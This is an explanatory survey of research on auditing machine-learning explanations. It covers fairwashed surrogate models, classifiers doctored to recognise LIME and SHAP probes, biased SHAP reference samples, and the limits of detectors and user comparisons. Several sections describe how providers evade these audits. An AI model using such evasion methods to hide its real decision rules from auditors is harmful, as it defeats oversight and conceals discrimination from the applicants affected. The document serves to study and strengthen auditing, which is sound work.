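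The paper overstates these results. It claims in the abstract that the detector is robust to an informed adversary, in the introduction that such an adversary can only achieve parity gaps above 10 per cent, and in the conclusion that evasion significantly degrades fidelity. The result at 0.2 contradicts all three claims. The 10 per cent figure also cannot hold in general, because the Bank Marketing models had gaps of only 7 to 10 per cent before any manipulation.

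A strict threshold does restrict providers, but it would also flag many who had concealed almost nothing. For the same pairing of AdaBoost and logistic regression, surrogates with only 5 per cent fairwashing averaged 0.101, which is already above a threshold of 0.1.

Moderate concealment is harder to detect because, for small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. In the example, a surrogate halfway between the honest and the doctored one would show a gap of 8 points, half the honest surrogate's 16, but its divergence would be about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the doctored surrogate's 0.23. FRAUD-Detect is therefore better at stopping a bank from hiding a large gap completely than at stopping it from making the gap look tolerable.

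Some of the reported limits may also be too optimistic. The search for evasive surrogates covered only logistic regressions, and on Adult Income it did not find the smallest achievable gap, according to the appendix. A provider with a better search method could hide more unfairness.

A year before the detector appeared, two members of the same team and other co-authors found that fairwashed surrogates can often combine high fidelity with apparent fairness, even for people outside the group they were built to satisfy. An auditor therefore can't rely on exposing a surrogate by measuring its overall fidelity on new cases. Comparing errors between groups still works, because the rule about signed errors also holds for the new people. If the surrogate looks fairer than the model for them, its errors must differ by group.

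No independent test of FRAUD-Detect seems to have appeared since 2022. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) are cautious about it in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, noting that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will show some. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested detectors for a different deception, where a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to another input. Access to the model's inner layers made the biggest difference in those tests, and FRAUD-Detect doesn't use it. That result may not carry over to fairwashing, because the developer can't swap answers when customers already have their decisions.

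### Hiding a rule in a faithful surrogate

A surrogate can also mislead its readers while agreeing with the model every time. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month and never to ogres. A decision tree can describe this policy perfectly by testing species first and salary second, or the other way round. The usual tree-building method starts with whichever test best separates approvals from refusals in the sample. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that, because the bank supplies the sample, it can push the species test as far down the tree as it likes without changing its lending policy.

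The complete tree has perfect fidelity, so FRAUD-Detect has no errors to find. But the tree also rejects every ogre, so an auditor who runs applicants through it, rather than reading only the top of the tree, will see the full parity gap.

The danger is greater if a regulator asks for a short tree to make the explanation more readable. In Wilhelm and Zweig's sample of six elves and four ogres, three elves and two ogres earn more than 10 coins. A tree that stops after the question about salary approves all five, so it shows perfect parity, with half of each group getting a loan. In reality, the bank approves half the elves and no ogres. The tree is right about every elf, and its only errors are approving those two ogres. An auditor with the bank's real decisions would notice this, but a customer who received only the tree would not.

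### Fidelity within each group

Fidelity is much more useful when an auditor measures it separately for each group, because each percentage point of disagreement between the surrogate and the model can shift a group's approval rate by at most one point. If a surrogate approves both groups equally often and matches the model for 98 per cent of the people in each, the model's parity gap among those people cannot exceed 4 points. This limit holds regardless of the provider's motives or how it chose the surrogate. At 86 per cent in each group, the limit rises to 28 points, well above the 20-point gap that the bank in the example is hiding.

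How much a fair-looking surrogate proves therefore depends on how well simple models can imitate the real one. In the tests with an informed provider, surrogates for COMPAS had overall fidelities of roughly 65 to 90 per cent. If fidelity were the same for both groups, a surrogate could hide a gap of up to 70 points at the lowest fidelity and up to 20 at the highest. For Bank Marketing, fidelities were about 95 to 98 per cent, which on the same assumption would limit a hidden gap to between 4 and 10 points. Bank Marketing therefore has the tightest limit, and it is also the dataset where the divergence was least informative.

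## Can an auditor tell that a model or its reference data were doctored?

FRAUD-Detect needs a surrogate that the auditor can run on many people, so it cannot check LIME or SHAP explanations. An auditor who can query the model can compute these explanations instead of accepting the bank's, but they may still be misleading. Researchers have doctored models so that both tools' explanations hide an important feature, and have distorted SHAP explanations by using unrepresentative reference data.

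### Inconsistent answers

Both tools submit invented applicants, or probes, to the model, and some of these are absurd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a model that behaves abnormally on such inputs can hide its real behaviour. The explanation then describes how the model treats the probes rather than real applicants.

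Defenders use the same difference to detect a doctored model. Suppose the invented bank's model ignored the postcode whenever it scored a probe. It would still reject the applicant, whose score is 24, but it would approve a probe with almost the same income, debts and address, because the probe's score of 42 − 10 = 32 is above the pass mark of 30. One such contradiction proves little, since every model has a boundary where similar applicants get different decisions, but a doctored model should produce unusually many of them.

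Carmichael and Scheirer turned this idea into a test in *Unfooling Perturbation-based Post Hoc Explainers*. The auditor needs only the model's decisions, not its scores.

The auditor first collects records of real people and submits them to the model. For any later input, the detector finds the 15 most similar people in this collection and splits them into those who received the same decision as the input and those who received the opposite one. It takes the distance to the farthest person in each set and computes

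score = opposite / (opposite + same).

Suppose the model approves a probe whose farthest approved neighbour is at distance 3 and whose farthest refused neighbour is at distance 1. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, a low score, so approval looks odd for this kind of applicant. If all 15 neighbours had also been approved, the score would be 1. Statisticians call the method conditional anomaly detection because it detects decisions that are unusual given the applicant, not unusual applicants.

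To judge the model as a whole, the auditor scores another set of real people and the probes that LIME or SHAP generates around them. The test result is, in effect, the real people's average score minus the probes' average. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that someone doctored the model.

### Results for LIME and SHAP

Carmichael and Scheirer used COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, a dataset that combines US census and police figures from the 1990s. Their models based decisions entirely on race or sex. For each explanation tool, they tested three undoctored models, which discriminated openly, and five doctored ones. The table gives the results.

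| Dataset | LIME, undoctored | LIME, doctored | SHAP, undoctored | SHAP, doctored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every doctored model without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. That window is no wider than the typical variation between repeated runs (about 0.01), and the researchers found it after seeing the results. An auditor who had to fix one LIME threshold in advance would probably have made mistakes. Separate thresholds for each dataset would help, especially on COMPAS, where the gap is wide.

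SHAP was easier to defend because its probes are more realistic. An undoctored model treats them much like real people, so the test result stays near zero, whereas LIME's less realistic probes receive odd decisions even from an undoctored model. Realistic probes are also harder to tell from real people. The doctored models did so with 99 per cent accuracy for LIME's probes but only 71 to 85 per cent for SHAP's, so some real people got the decision meant for a probe. On German Credit, the model doctored against SHAP departed from its hidden rule for 17 per cent of real customers.

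The detector also worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, and its results became stable after about 1,000 probes. But realistic records can be expensive to collect, and a provider may charge for queries or notice a burst of them about nearly identical people. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest limiting the rate of queries and mixing together those about different applicants.

These results are promising but limited. Three undoctored models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since a test that wrongly flagged half of all such models would still clear all three one time in eight. The models were also unrealistically simple. For example, one rated every Black defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. A real credit model has a more irregular decision boundary, so even without doctoring, its decisions would probably differ more often from those for similar cases.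 The doctored models used a 2020 design that did not account for the detector.

### Recovering the explanation

The same scores can help repair an explanation. The auditor discards the probes with the most anomalous decisions, generates new ones until enough remain, and computes LIME or SHAP from the probes it kept.

Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly the repaired explanations ranked the feature the model really used. On their scale, explanations of undoctored models scored only between 0.08 and 0.31. For one doctored COMPAS model, the repair raised the LIME score from 0.10 to 0.31, as high as for the undoctored model. For German Credit, the SHAP score rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The SHAP score for COMPAS rose much less, from 0.24 to between 0.26 and 0.28. In one case from Communities and Crime, the repair made race more prominent as the second most important feature but did not restore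 it to first place.

Repairing a manipulated explanation can identify the feature the provider is hiding, whereas detection only indicates that something is hidden. If that feature is the applicant's sex, the auditor has an incriminating explanation that the provider tried to suppress.

### Occasional and slight manipulation

Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider that manipulates only some of the time. Because their detector compares averages, the signal should shrink in proportion to how often the provider manipulates. With SHAP on COMPAS, the test result rose from −0.02 to 0.20 when the provider always tried to deceive. If it did so for one applicant in four, the result would be about 0.035, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of zero but not at 0.12.

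Occasional manipulation also hides less, because three in four applicants would still get explanations that reveal the feature. The tactic therefore mainly helps a provider that can guess which cases the auditor will examine.

Carmichael and Scheirer cite *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) as evidence that rare manipulation is hard to detect, but its experiments varied the strength of the manipulation, not its frequency. Schneider and colleagues trained neural networks to classify film reviews and scientific abstracts, with explanations that marked the words behind each classification. They then created deceptive versions by omitting some of the words, distorting the words' importance or misreporting the classification itself.

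A detector trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive output was rarely more than 60 per cent accurate when the manipulation was slight, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent, but it was more than 90 per cent accurate when the manipulation was strong. If the detector errs equally often on honest and deceptive output, an alarm is 1.5 times as likely for deceptive output as for honest output at 60 per cent accuracy, and 9 times as likely at 90 per cent.

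An auditor will seldom have examples of a bank's explanations labelled as deceptive, so Schneider and colleagues also trained 35 imitations of the provider's model on its reported decisions. They generated explanations for each imitation and checked whether the provider's explanations differed from these more than the imitations' explanations differed from one another. The method worked well even for small omissions. Random distortion was harder to detect, and on the film reviews the method caught every deceptive model only when the distortion could change a word's importance by up to 80 per cent. The method works best when the auditor knows roughly what type of model the provider uses.

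### Restricting the probes to realistic inputs

An auditor can try to make deception harder instead of looking for signs of it. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) replaces the usual probes with realistic records from a data generator, a program that learns the patterns in real records and produces similar new ones. A doctored model is then less likely to distinguish an explanation tool's probes from real records. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists this kind of focused sampling among the main proposed defences.

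Carmichael and Scheirer describe three variants that weaken the known attack on LIME and SHAP. Neighborhood SHAP compares the applicant with people who resemble her, though they find it unclear how good the resulting explanations are. CLIME needs experts to write down which combinations of features are possible, and it works only with categorical data. EMaP changes an applicant's features in ways that preserve the overall shape of the data.

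All these approaches require someone to estimate what is realistic. A bank that supplies the data for that estimate can doctor those data too, and an auditor who collects the data independently faces the same expense as with the detector. A generator also tends to be least accurate for people who are rare in its training data, and these people may have the most reason to complain.

Restricting a tool to realistic applicants can also remove the comparisons that would reveal a rule. Suppose almost everyone in the invented bank's penalised district earns less than €45,000. The tool would then test few high earners from that district, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the address from that of income. It might attribute part of the 8-point penalty to low income, which would make the bank look better even though nobody had doctored anything.

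### Combining explanations and scoring them

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value, because the two tools fail in different ways. SHAP begins to mislead when a doctored model is only moderately good at recognising probes, but it gets worse gradually. LIME fails only when the model is better at recognising them, but then it fails abruptly. On COMPAS, the only dataset tested, the combination began to fail at about the same point as LIME but declined more gradually.

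Chauhan and colleagues concede that nobody had built a doctored model to fool the combination. Multiplying the two tools' weights seems risky against such a model, because if either tool gives race a weight of zero, the product is also zero. Completely fooling one tool would therefore be enough to fool the combination.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, a method that tests explanations using real people rather than invented ones. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for an applicant and finds the people most similar to her on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision about her from the model's decisions about them. An explanation method's score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is correct. If sex determined the decisions, explanations that name sex should score close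 to 1.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on the same three datasets as Carmichael and Scheirer, with ten doctored models. Explanations that named the feature each model really used scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so AXE ranked the true explanation higher in all ten cases. Two older measures, based on how much the output changes when a feature is altered, failed in three and seven of the ten cases. Like LIME and SHAP, they rely on unrealistic inputs, so the same models fooled them.

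The test was easy because each model used a single feature, which was almost bound to predict its decisions, and because the doctored models followed the 2020 design and were not built to fool AXE. At the invented bank, income and debts affect most applicants more than the postcode does, so AXE might prefer an explanation that names income and omits the postcode.

A low AXE score isn't proof of dishonesty either. When Rawal and colleagues explained a single diabetes prediction with four standard methods, the scores ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, although nobody had tampered with the model.

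### Tests of the reference data

Auditors who use SHAP also have to check the people the tool compares an applicant with. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider a company that shows the auditor its model's outputs for everyone but, for privacy reasons, provides complete records for only a sample. The auditor runs two statistical tests to check whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw from the full set. Laberge and colleagues confirmed that the tests wrongly flagged no more than 5 per cent of honest samples.

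In 46 trials on four datasets, a provider that knew the tests typically cut the sensitive feature's attribution by about half on two datasets and by about 90 per cent on the other two. The auditor consistently failed to notice. The same tests had systematically caught an earlier technique, whose designers had not tried to keep the altered data close to the original.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger set of tests. In its scenario, a provider chooses the sample on which an auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio. This ratio is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher, and in US practice a value below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign. A supervisory authority with access to all the data then applies seven tests. Some compare only decisions and group membership, while others use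 all the features.

The provider also knew these tests. The table shows the highest ratio the provider could present without failing any of them, using samples of 10 or 20 per cent of the data.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
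| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank Account Fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven datasets, the provider could not get the ratio near 0.8. In the other three, it reached 0.8 even with the larger sample. Two of those three had started fairly close to 0.8. In the Bank Account Fraud dataset, only about one person in a hundred had the outcome in question, so changing a few records could move the ratio a long way.

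Larger samples left less room for manipulation in every dataset. Combining tests also helped, because some techniques that passed one kind of test failed another. But combining tests also raises the rate of false alarms, which the table does not show. Each test allows 5 per cent false alarms, so if the seven were independent, about 30 per cent of honest samples would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but an auditor should measure it before accusing anyone.

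### Which traces a manipulator cannot avoid

A provider that wants to keep discriminating has to apply its hidden rule to real customers, so the decisions about them will show traces of it whatever the explanations look like. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two people differ only in a feature that the explanations omit, and the model decides differently about them, an auditor who sees both cases can detect the omission. Two applicants to the invented bank with the same finances and different postcodes could be such a pair.

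Real data may not contain a suitable pair, but the auditor can create one by changing an address, as long as both versions are realistic enough for the model to treat them as customers. The auditor also needs to know the true decisions. Schneider and colleagues prove that some false reports of decisions are impossible to identify without outside knowledge, for example when a provider consistently swaps the two labels.

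A model that deceives an explanation tool through its answers has to treat at least some probes differently from real people, because a tool that works properly would reveal the hidden rule if the model applied it to every probe. This inconsistency was conspicuous in the tests of the nearest-neighbour detector, where the models tried to deceive on every probe they recognised and the probes were often easy to recognise. A provider that prepared for the detector could probably make it less obvious. An alarm would then still count against the provider, but a pass would be almost no evidence of honesty, because its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

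Someone who manipulates the reference data has to choose an unusual mix of people, because a typical mix would give roughly the true SHAP values. The model's outputs for that sample can still look normal, which is why the tests Laberge and colleagues used missed the deception. An auditor can check more directly by recomputing the SHAP values with a random sample that the provider did not choose. Values from random samples cluster around the true value, so a large disagreement would be hard to explain by chance. Lafargue and colleagues likewise advise auditors not to let the provider choose the sample freely.

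None of these checks would catch a bank that simply chose a flattering model and used it for customers and probes alike.

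## Can people catch false explanations by comparing the ones they received?

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We refused you because you earn less than €45,000." If that was the real reason, the bank should also have refused everyone else who earns less than €45,000. She can't check that from one letter, but a group of applicants might be able to by comparing their letters and decisions.

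The legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out the general argument in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally broader than the decision it supports, so people who give one commit themselves to deciding other cases the same way whenever the reason applies. They can still depart from it, but they then have to explain what was different.

This commitment gives applicants something definite to compare. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the maxim that like cases should be treated alike almost empty until somebody specifies what makes two cases alike. Any two loan applicants differ in some way, and a bank that gives no reason can always cite a difference. Once it has named income as its reason, it can't as easily cite the applicants' different jobs instead.

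### Same reason, same decision

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two measures. Consistency is the chance that a random person who received the same explanation as the applicant got the same decision. Sufficiency is the chance that a random person to whom her explanation applies got the same decision, even if that person received a different explanation. Averaging either measure over all applicants gives the whole system a score between 0 and 1.

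An example from US census data shows how consistency and sufficiency differ. A model predicted that a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing earned no more than $50,000. The team explained this prediction with Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same prediction. In the test data, 2,364 people received the same explanation, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so consistency was perfect. But 7,438 people met its conditions, and the model predicted a high income for 389 of them, so sufficiency was 0.95.

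Only sufficiency is useful to someone holding a refusal letter. A bank that explains only its refusals gets a perfect consistency score whatever it writes, because no approved applicant receives such a letter. If the letter gives an income below €45,000 as the reason, she has to find people who earn less than that and got their loans, since a group of only refused applicants would never find a contradiction.

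SHAP explanations are always consistent too. A person's SHAP values add up to the gap between her score and the reference group's average, so two people with identical values must have the same score. When the invented bank compares its applicant only with people from her own district, her postcode gets a value of zero. Everyone with the same three SHAP values also scores 24, and the bank refuses them all. An auditor who checks consistency therefore finds nothing wrong, even though the explanation hides the effect of the postcode.

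Sufficiency doesn't help with SHAP, because a list of SHAP values doesn't specify who else it applies to. *DISCRET* (2024), a later paper on estimating treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for rule-based explanations.

### How many letters the comparison needs

To estimate either measure, an auditor takes each person in a sample, finds the others who received the same explanation (or to whom it applies), and calculates what fraction of them got the same decision as that person. People without a match count as zero, so the estimate starts too low and rises as the auditor collects more explanations.

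Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most ε if the sample contains at least

K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

people, where K is the number of different explanations in use. For a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), this comes to about 6,800 letters per explanation. The formula is very cautious. The more detailed bound behind it gives only about 410 letters in total for ten standard reasons, and about 7,800 for 2,048 reasons. In an experiment with a decision tree that offered 2,048 explanations, all of them true, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 people.

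A bank with ten standard letters is therefore fairly easy to check. But if every applicant receives a unique explanation, no sample is large enough. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation systems can then look identical in every sample even though one scores 1 on both measures and the other 0.5. With SHAP, hardly any two people in the census data had exactly the same values, so its estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, but on a chess dataset none of the five ways of simplifying the values raised it above 0.35.

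### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. A woman told that her white shoes are the problem can confirm that her shoes are white and that she was turned away, but not that white shoes keep everyone out. A single recipient can never expose such a lie, because half of all possible innocent rules would have led to the same decision about her.

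If she then sees someone else walk in wearing white shoes, she knows the excuse was false. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two people who match on every feature the provider may legitimately use but get different decisions. A model that uses only those features cannot produce such a pair. If a hidden feature ever changes a decision, at least one incoherent pair must exist among the possible applicants, though perhaps not among the real ones.

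The invented bank refused the applicant because of her postcode. A reason that mentions only her income and debts would also apply to someone with the same finances outside the district, who gets the loan. So any reason that leaves out the postcode has exceptions.

To find out how common incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a version of German Credit with 24 features, four of which they treated as forbidden. For each network, they took 50 customers, replaced each customer's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49, and counted how often the decision changed.

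| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs to test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how many pairs someone must test without finding a contradiction to bring the risk of having missed the discrimination below 1 per cent. These estimates are higher than the average rates imply. At a steady rate of 4.25 per cent, for example, 106 pairs would be enough. Putting random values into one forbidden feature changed 8.09 per cent of decisions, but a provider may notice that such profiles are artificial.

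Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little hope of finding a contradiction. But they did not build these networks to discriminate, so the low rates mostly reflect how little the networks happened to depend on the four features. Their preprint, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), relates the odds to the severity of the discrimination. If belonging to the favoured group never hurts an applicant and the groups are otherwise alike, the chance that a matched pair is incoherent equals the difference between the groups' approval rates. With approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent, one matched pair in five would be incoherent, and a user who checked 21 pairs would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a gap of 2 points, the same chance would require 228 pairs.

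An incoherent pair of explanations is close to proof that a model uses forbidden features, unless the records contain a mistake or the model uses a legitimate feature that the auditor doesn't know about. Finding no incoherent pair is weaker evidence that the model is fair. If changing the forbidden features alters 4.25 per cent of a model's decisions, there is still an 11 per cent chance that 50 pairs will all be coherent. A fair model never produces an incoherent pair, so the likelihood ratio of the unfair model to a fair one is 0.11.

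All these pairs came from editing a customer's file and resubmitting it, which requires query access. People who can only compare letters have to find close matches among real applicants. The preprint recommends that users pool their observations, as researchers did with 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing, but it warns that a public pool would need careful anonymisation. Even in a large pool, few strangers will have exactly the same income, debts and job history.

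### An explanation as a region and a rule

The auditing framework in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) does not require exact matches. An auditor or a group of users collects a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each one received, and cannot query the model further. Von Luxburg also co-authored the critique by Bordt and colleagues.

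Each explanation consists of a region R around the applicant and a simple rule g that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions f within that region. For example, R might contain everyone who earns between €40,000 and €45,000 and owes between €8,000 and €12,000, and g might be that the bank refuses them all. Anchors explanations have this form. LIME explanations fit less neatly, because their rule is a linear formula and they often don't state where the region ends.

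The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

local loss = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R]

In the example, applicants in the region who live in the penalised district cannot score 30, so the bank refuses them all. If incomes and debts are spread evenly over the region, the bank approves 90 per cent of the region's other applicants. If a quarter of the region's applicants live in the district, the rule that the bank refuses everyone in the region is wrong for 67.5 per cent of them, and a handful of comparisons would expose it.

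The auditor then chooses a threshold γ for how bad an explanation may be. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

explainability loss = Pr[local loss ≥ γ]

With γ = 0.1, an explanation counts as bad if it is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg considered averaging the local losses instead, but a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

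The last quantity, locality (λ), is the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region covers. The name is slightly confusing because a higher locality means broader regions.

### The lower and upper bounds

The auditor has to accept two kinds of error: a relative error ε₁ in the threshold, and an error ε₂ in the estimated share of bad explanations. Let ε be the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. If the auditor has no more than

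c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, the estimate misses the permitted range with a probability of at least one third. The result assumes small tolerances, a threshold below one third and data in which some feature varies continuously. For small ε, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the regions nearly doubles the work.

Two imaginary banks illustrate the difficulty. At the first, every explanation is wrong for 10 per cent of the people it covers. At the second, half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20 per cent. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the explainability loss is zero at the first bank and 50 per cent at the second. But an auditor who can test each explanation on only one other applicant will find mismatches 10 per cent of the time at both. To tell the banks apart, the auditor needs at least two comparisons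 for the same explanation. The proof uses more elaborate models of this kind, which the auditor cannot tell apart until many cases fall in one region.

This is a worst case, because the models in the proof assign approvals and refusals at random within each region. A bank that wants its loans repaid would be unlikely to use such a model.

The upper bound comes from a method that works for any model. The auditor sets some applicants aside, finds everyone else who falls within each one's region, and counts how often the rule fails. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about

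1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. The number again grows in proportion to 1/λ, so broad regions make auditing possible, but the formal guarantee is expensive. With γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all set to 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the method requires about 52,000 comparison cases in each region. A rougher check needs far fewer. With 100 cases in a region, an auditor can measure a failure rate of 10 per cent with a standard error of 3 points. For a reason that covers 1 per cent of applicants, that means collecting about 10,000 of them.

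### How quickly a region empties

Suppose applicants have 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and an explanation covers a tenth of each range. The region it covers then contains 0.1²⁰ of applicants, or one in 10²⁰. In practice, no two recipients will fall in the same region, so they have nothing to compare. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constants in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof give a lower bound of about 10¹⁷ cases.

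The table shows how the region shrinks as the explanation restricts more features. The last two columns give the number of applicants needed to expect a single comparison.

| Features restricted to a tenth of their range | Share of applicants covered | Applicants needed to test one particular letter | Applicants needed to test any letter in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | about 10 |
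| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | about 100,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | about 10 billion |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because a group of n people can test each member's explanation on every other member, which gives n(n − 1) tests. The lower bound applies to an auditor who wants to measure the explainability loss. A group that only wants to catch the bank in a contradiction can use all of these tests, so it may succeed with far less data. Even so, with 20 restricted features it would need more people than there are in the world.

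Only the features that the explanation restricts count here, so a letter that mentions only income and debts restricts two features, even if the model uses 20. Real features are also correlated, so regions usually contain more people than the multiplication gives. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that only an auditor with deeper access to the model could. But they also accept that Anchors explanations can be auditable when the data form a table with few features. A short, rule-like reason for refusing a loan is much closer to that case than to an explanation of an image classifier's output, which may fit hardly any picture except the one it explains.

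### Broad reasons and narrow ones

A provider can avoid contradiction by making its explanations narrow. The invented bank could narrow the income range from between €40,000 and €45,000 to between €41,900 and €42,100, and the debt range to between €9,900 and €10,100. The rule "we refuse them all" would still be false, since the bank approves everyone in these ranges who lives outside the district, but hardly any other applicants would fall within them to reveal this. If nobody else does, the comparison finds no contradiction whether or not the letter is true, so the lack of a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 1.

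But a narrow explanation does not prove bad faith. For the census example, Dasgupta and colleagues ran a stricter version of Anchors. The resulting explanation covered 1,690 people instead of 7,438 and had 35 exceptions instead of 389, so it was narrower but more accurate. It was not obviously more helpful, because one of its three conditions was a statistical weight attached to the census record, from which the man can learn nothing about his prospects.

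Sometimes an honest provider cannot give an explanation that is both broad and accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an artificial population in three thin spherical layers, with a model that treats the middle layer differently from the other two. They consider explanations that combine a straight-line rule with a ball-shaped region. Any such explanation given to someone in the outer layer is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

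A regulator can discourage narrow reasons by requiring each letter to state whom the reason covers, how many of last year's applicants fell into that group, and what share of them the bank refused. If the bank used the broader region of €40,000 to €45,000, it would have to admit that it refused only 32.5 per cent of the people covered, or lie about a number the regulator can check against the loan records. If it used the narrow region, it would have to disclose that the reason covered almost nobody. The regulator could also set a minimum coverage, although banks with complicated models would then have to tolerate more exceptions or switch to simpler models.

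This framework does not apply to SHAP, because SHAP values come with neither a region nor a local rule. A bank required to state its coverage could not comply by sending out SHAP values alone.

A broad reason can be consistent with every other applicant's explanation and still omit something important, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing their audit a necessary but not sufficient condition for trust. Suppose an applicant from the penalised district has an income that exceeds her debts by €25,000. The bank can truthfully tell her that it refuses everyone for whom this difference is below €30,000. No other applicant's letter will contradict that. She would have been refused without the postcode rule, but she won't learn from the comparison that the rule exists. The rule does change the outcome for people in the district whose income exceeds their debts by at least €30,000 but less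 than €38,000. The bank cannot give them a reason that omits the postcode and still holds for applicants with the same finances elsewhere.

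## If many explanations are valid, what does one of them still rule out?

The bank in the example can choose among many true explanations, but some explanations would be false. It can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with €6,000 more income, but not with €2,000 more, because her score would then be 26 and the pass mark is 30. A defender of explanations can therefore reply to the critics that each true explanation rules out some of the models the bank might have been using, even if many other explanations are also true.

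The letter about income rules out the possibility that the bank refuses everyone from her district, since it would have approved her without a change of address. But the letter doesn't rule out the 8-point penalty. A fair bank that ignored postcodes and set its pass mark at 38 would give her a score of 32 and send her the same letter. So the reply is correct, but its value depends on how much a particular explanation rules out.

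### Before and after the explanation

Günther and colleagues, who include two authors of the Tübingen critique, define this precisely. They start with a set F of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Once she learns her score, she can cross off every model in F that would have given her a different one. The explanation then lets her cross off every remaining model for which it would be false. If f is the bank's model and x₀ is the applicant, the two shortlists are

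F_predict = the models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one model from the first list, which is an easy requirement to meet. For example, a decision tree's score changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the applicant learns that the slope is zero at her position, she can exclude only trees with a step at exactly that point, and she still knows nothing about how the bank treats anyone else.

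To be informative, an explanation must restrict how the model could treat other people. Specifically, if we draw a large enough random sample of applicants, there must be some chance that the models in F_explain cannot produce every pattern of scores that the models in F_predict could give that sample.

### Which explanations pass

The table summarises the theorems. Gradient explanations give the slope of the score in each feature, and Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of these. An anchor is a rule of the kind the Anchors method produces, together with the share of people it covers who get the same decision as the applicant.

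| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with a limit on its steepness | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree, of any depth |
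| Counterfactual from a search program | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
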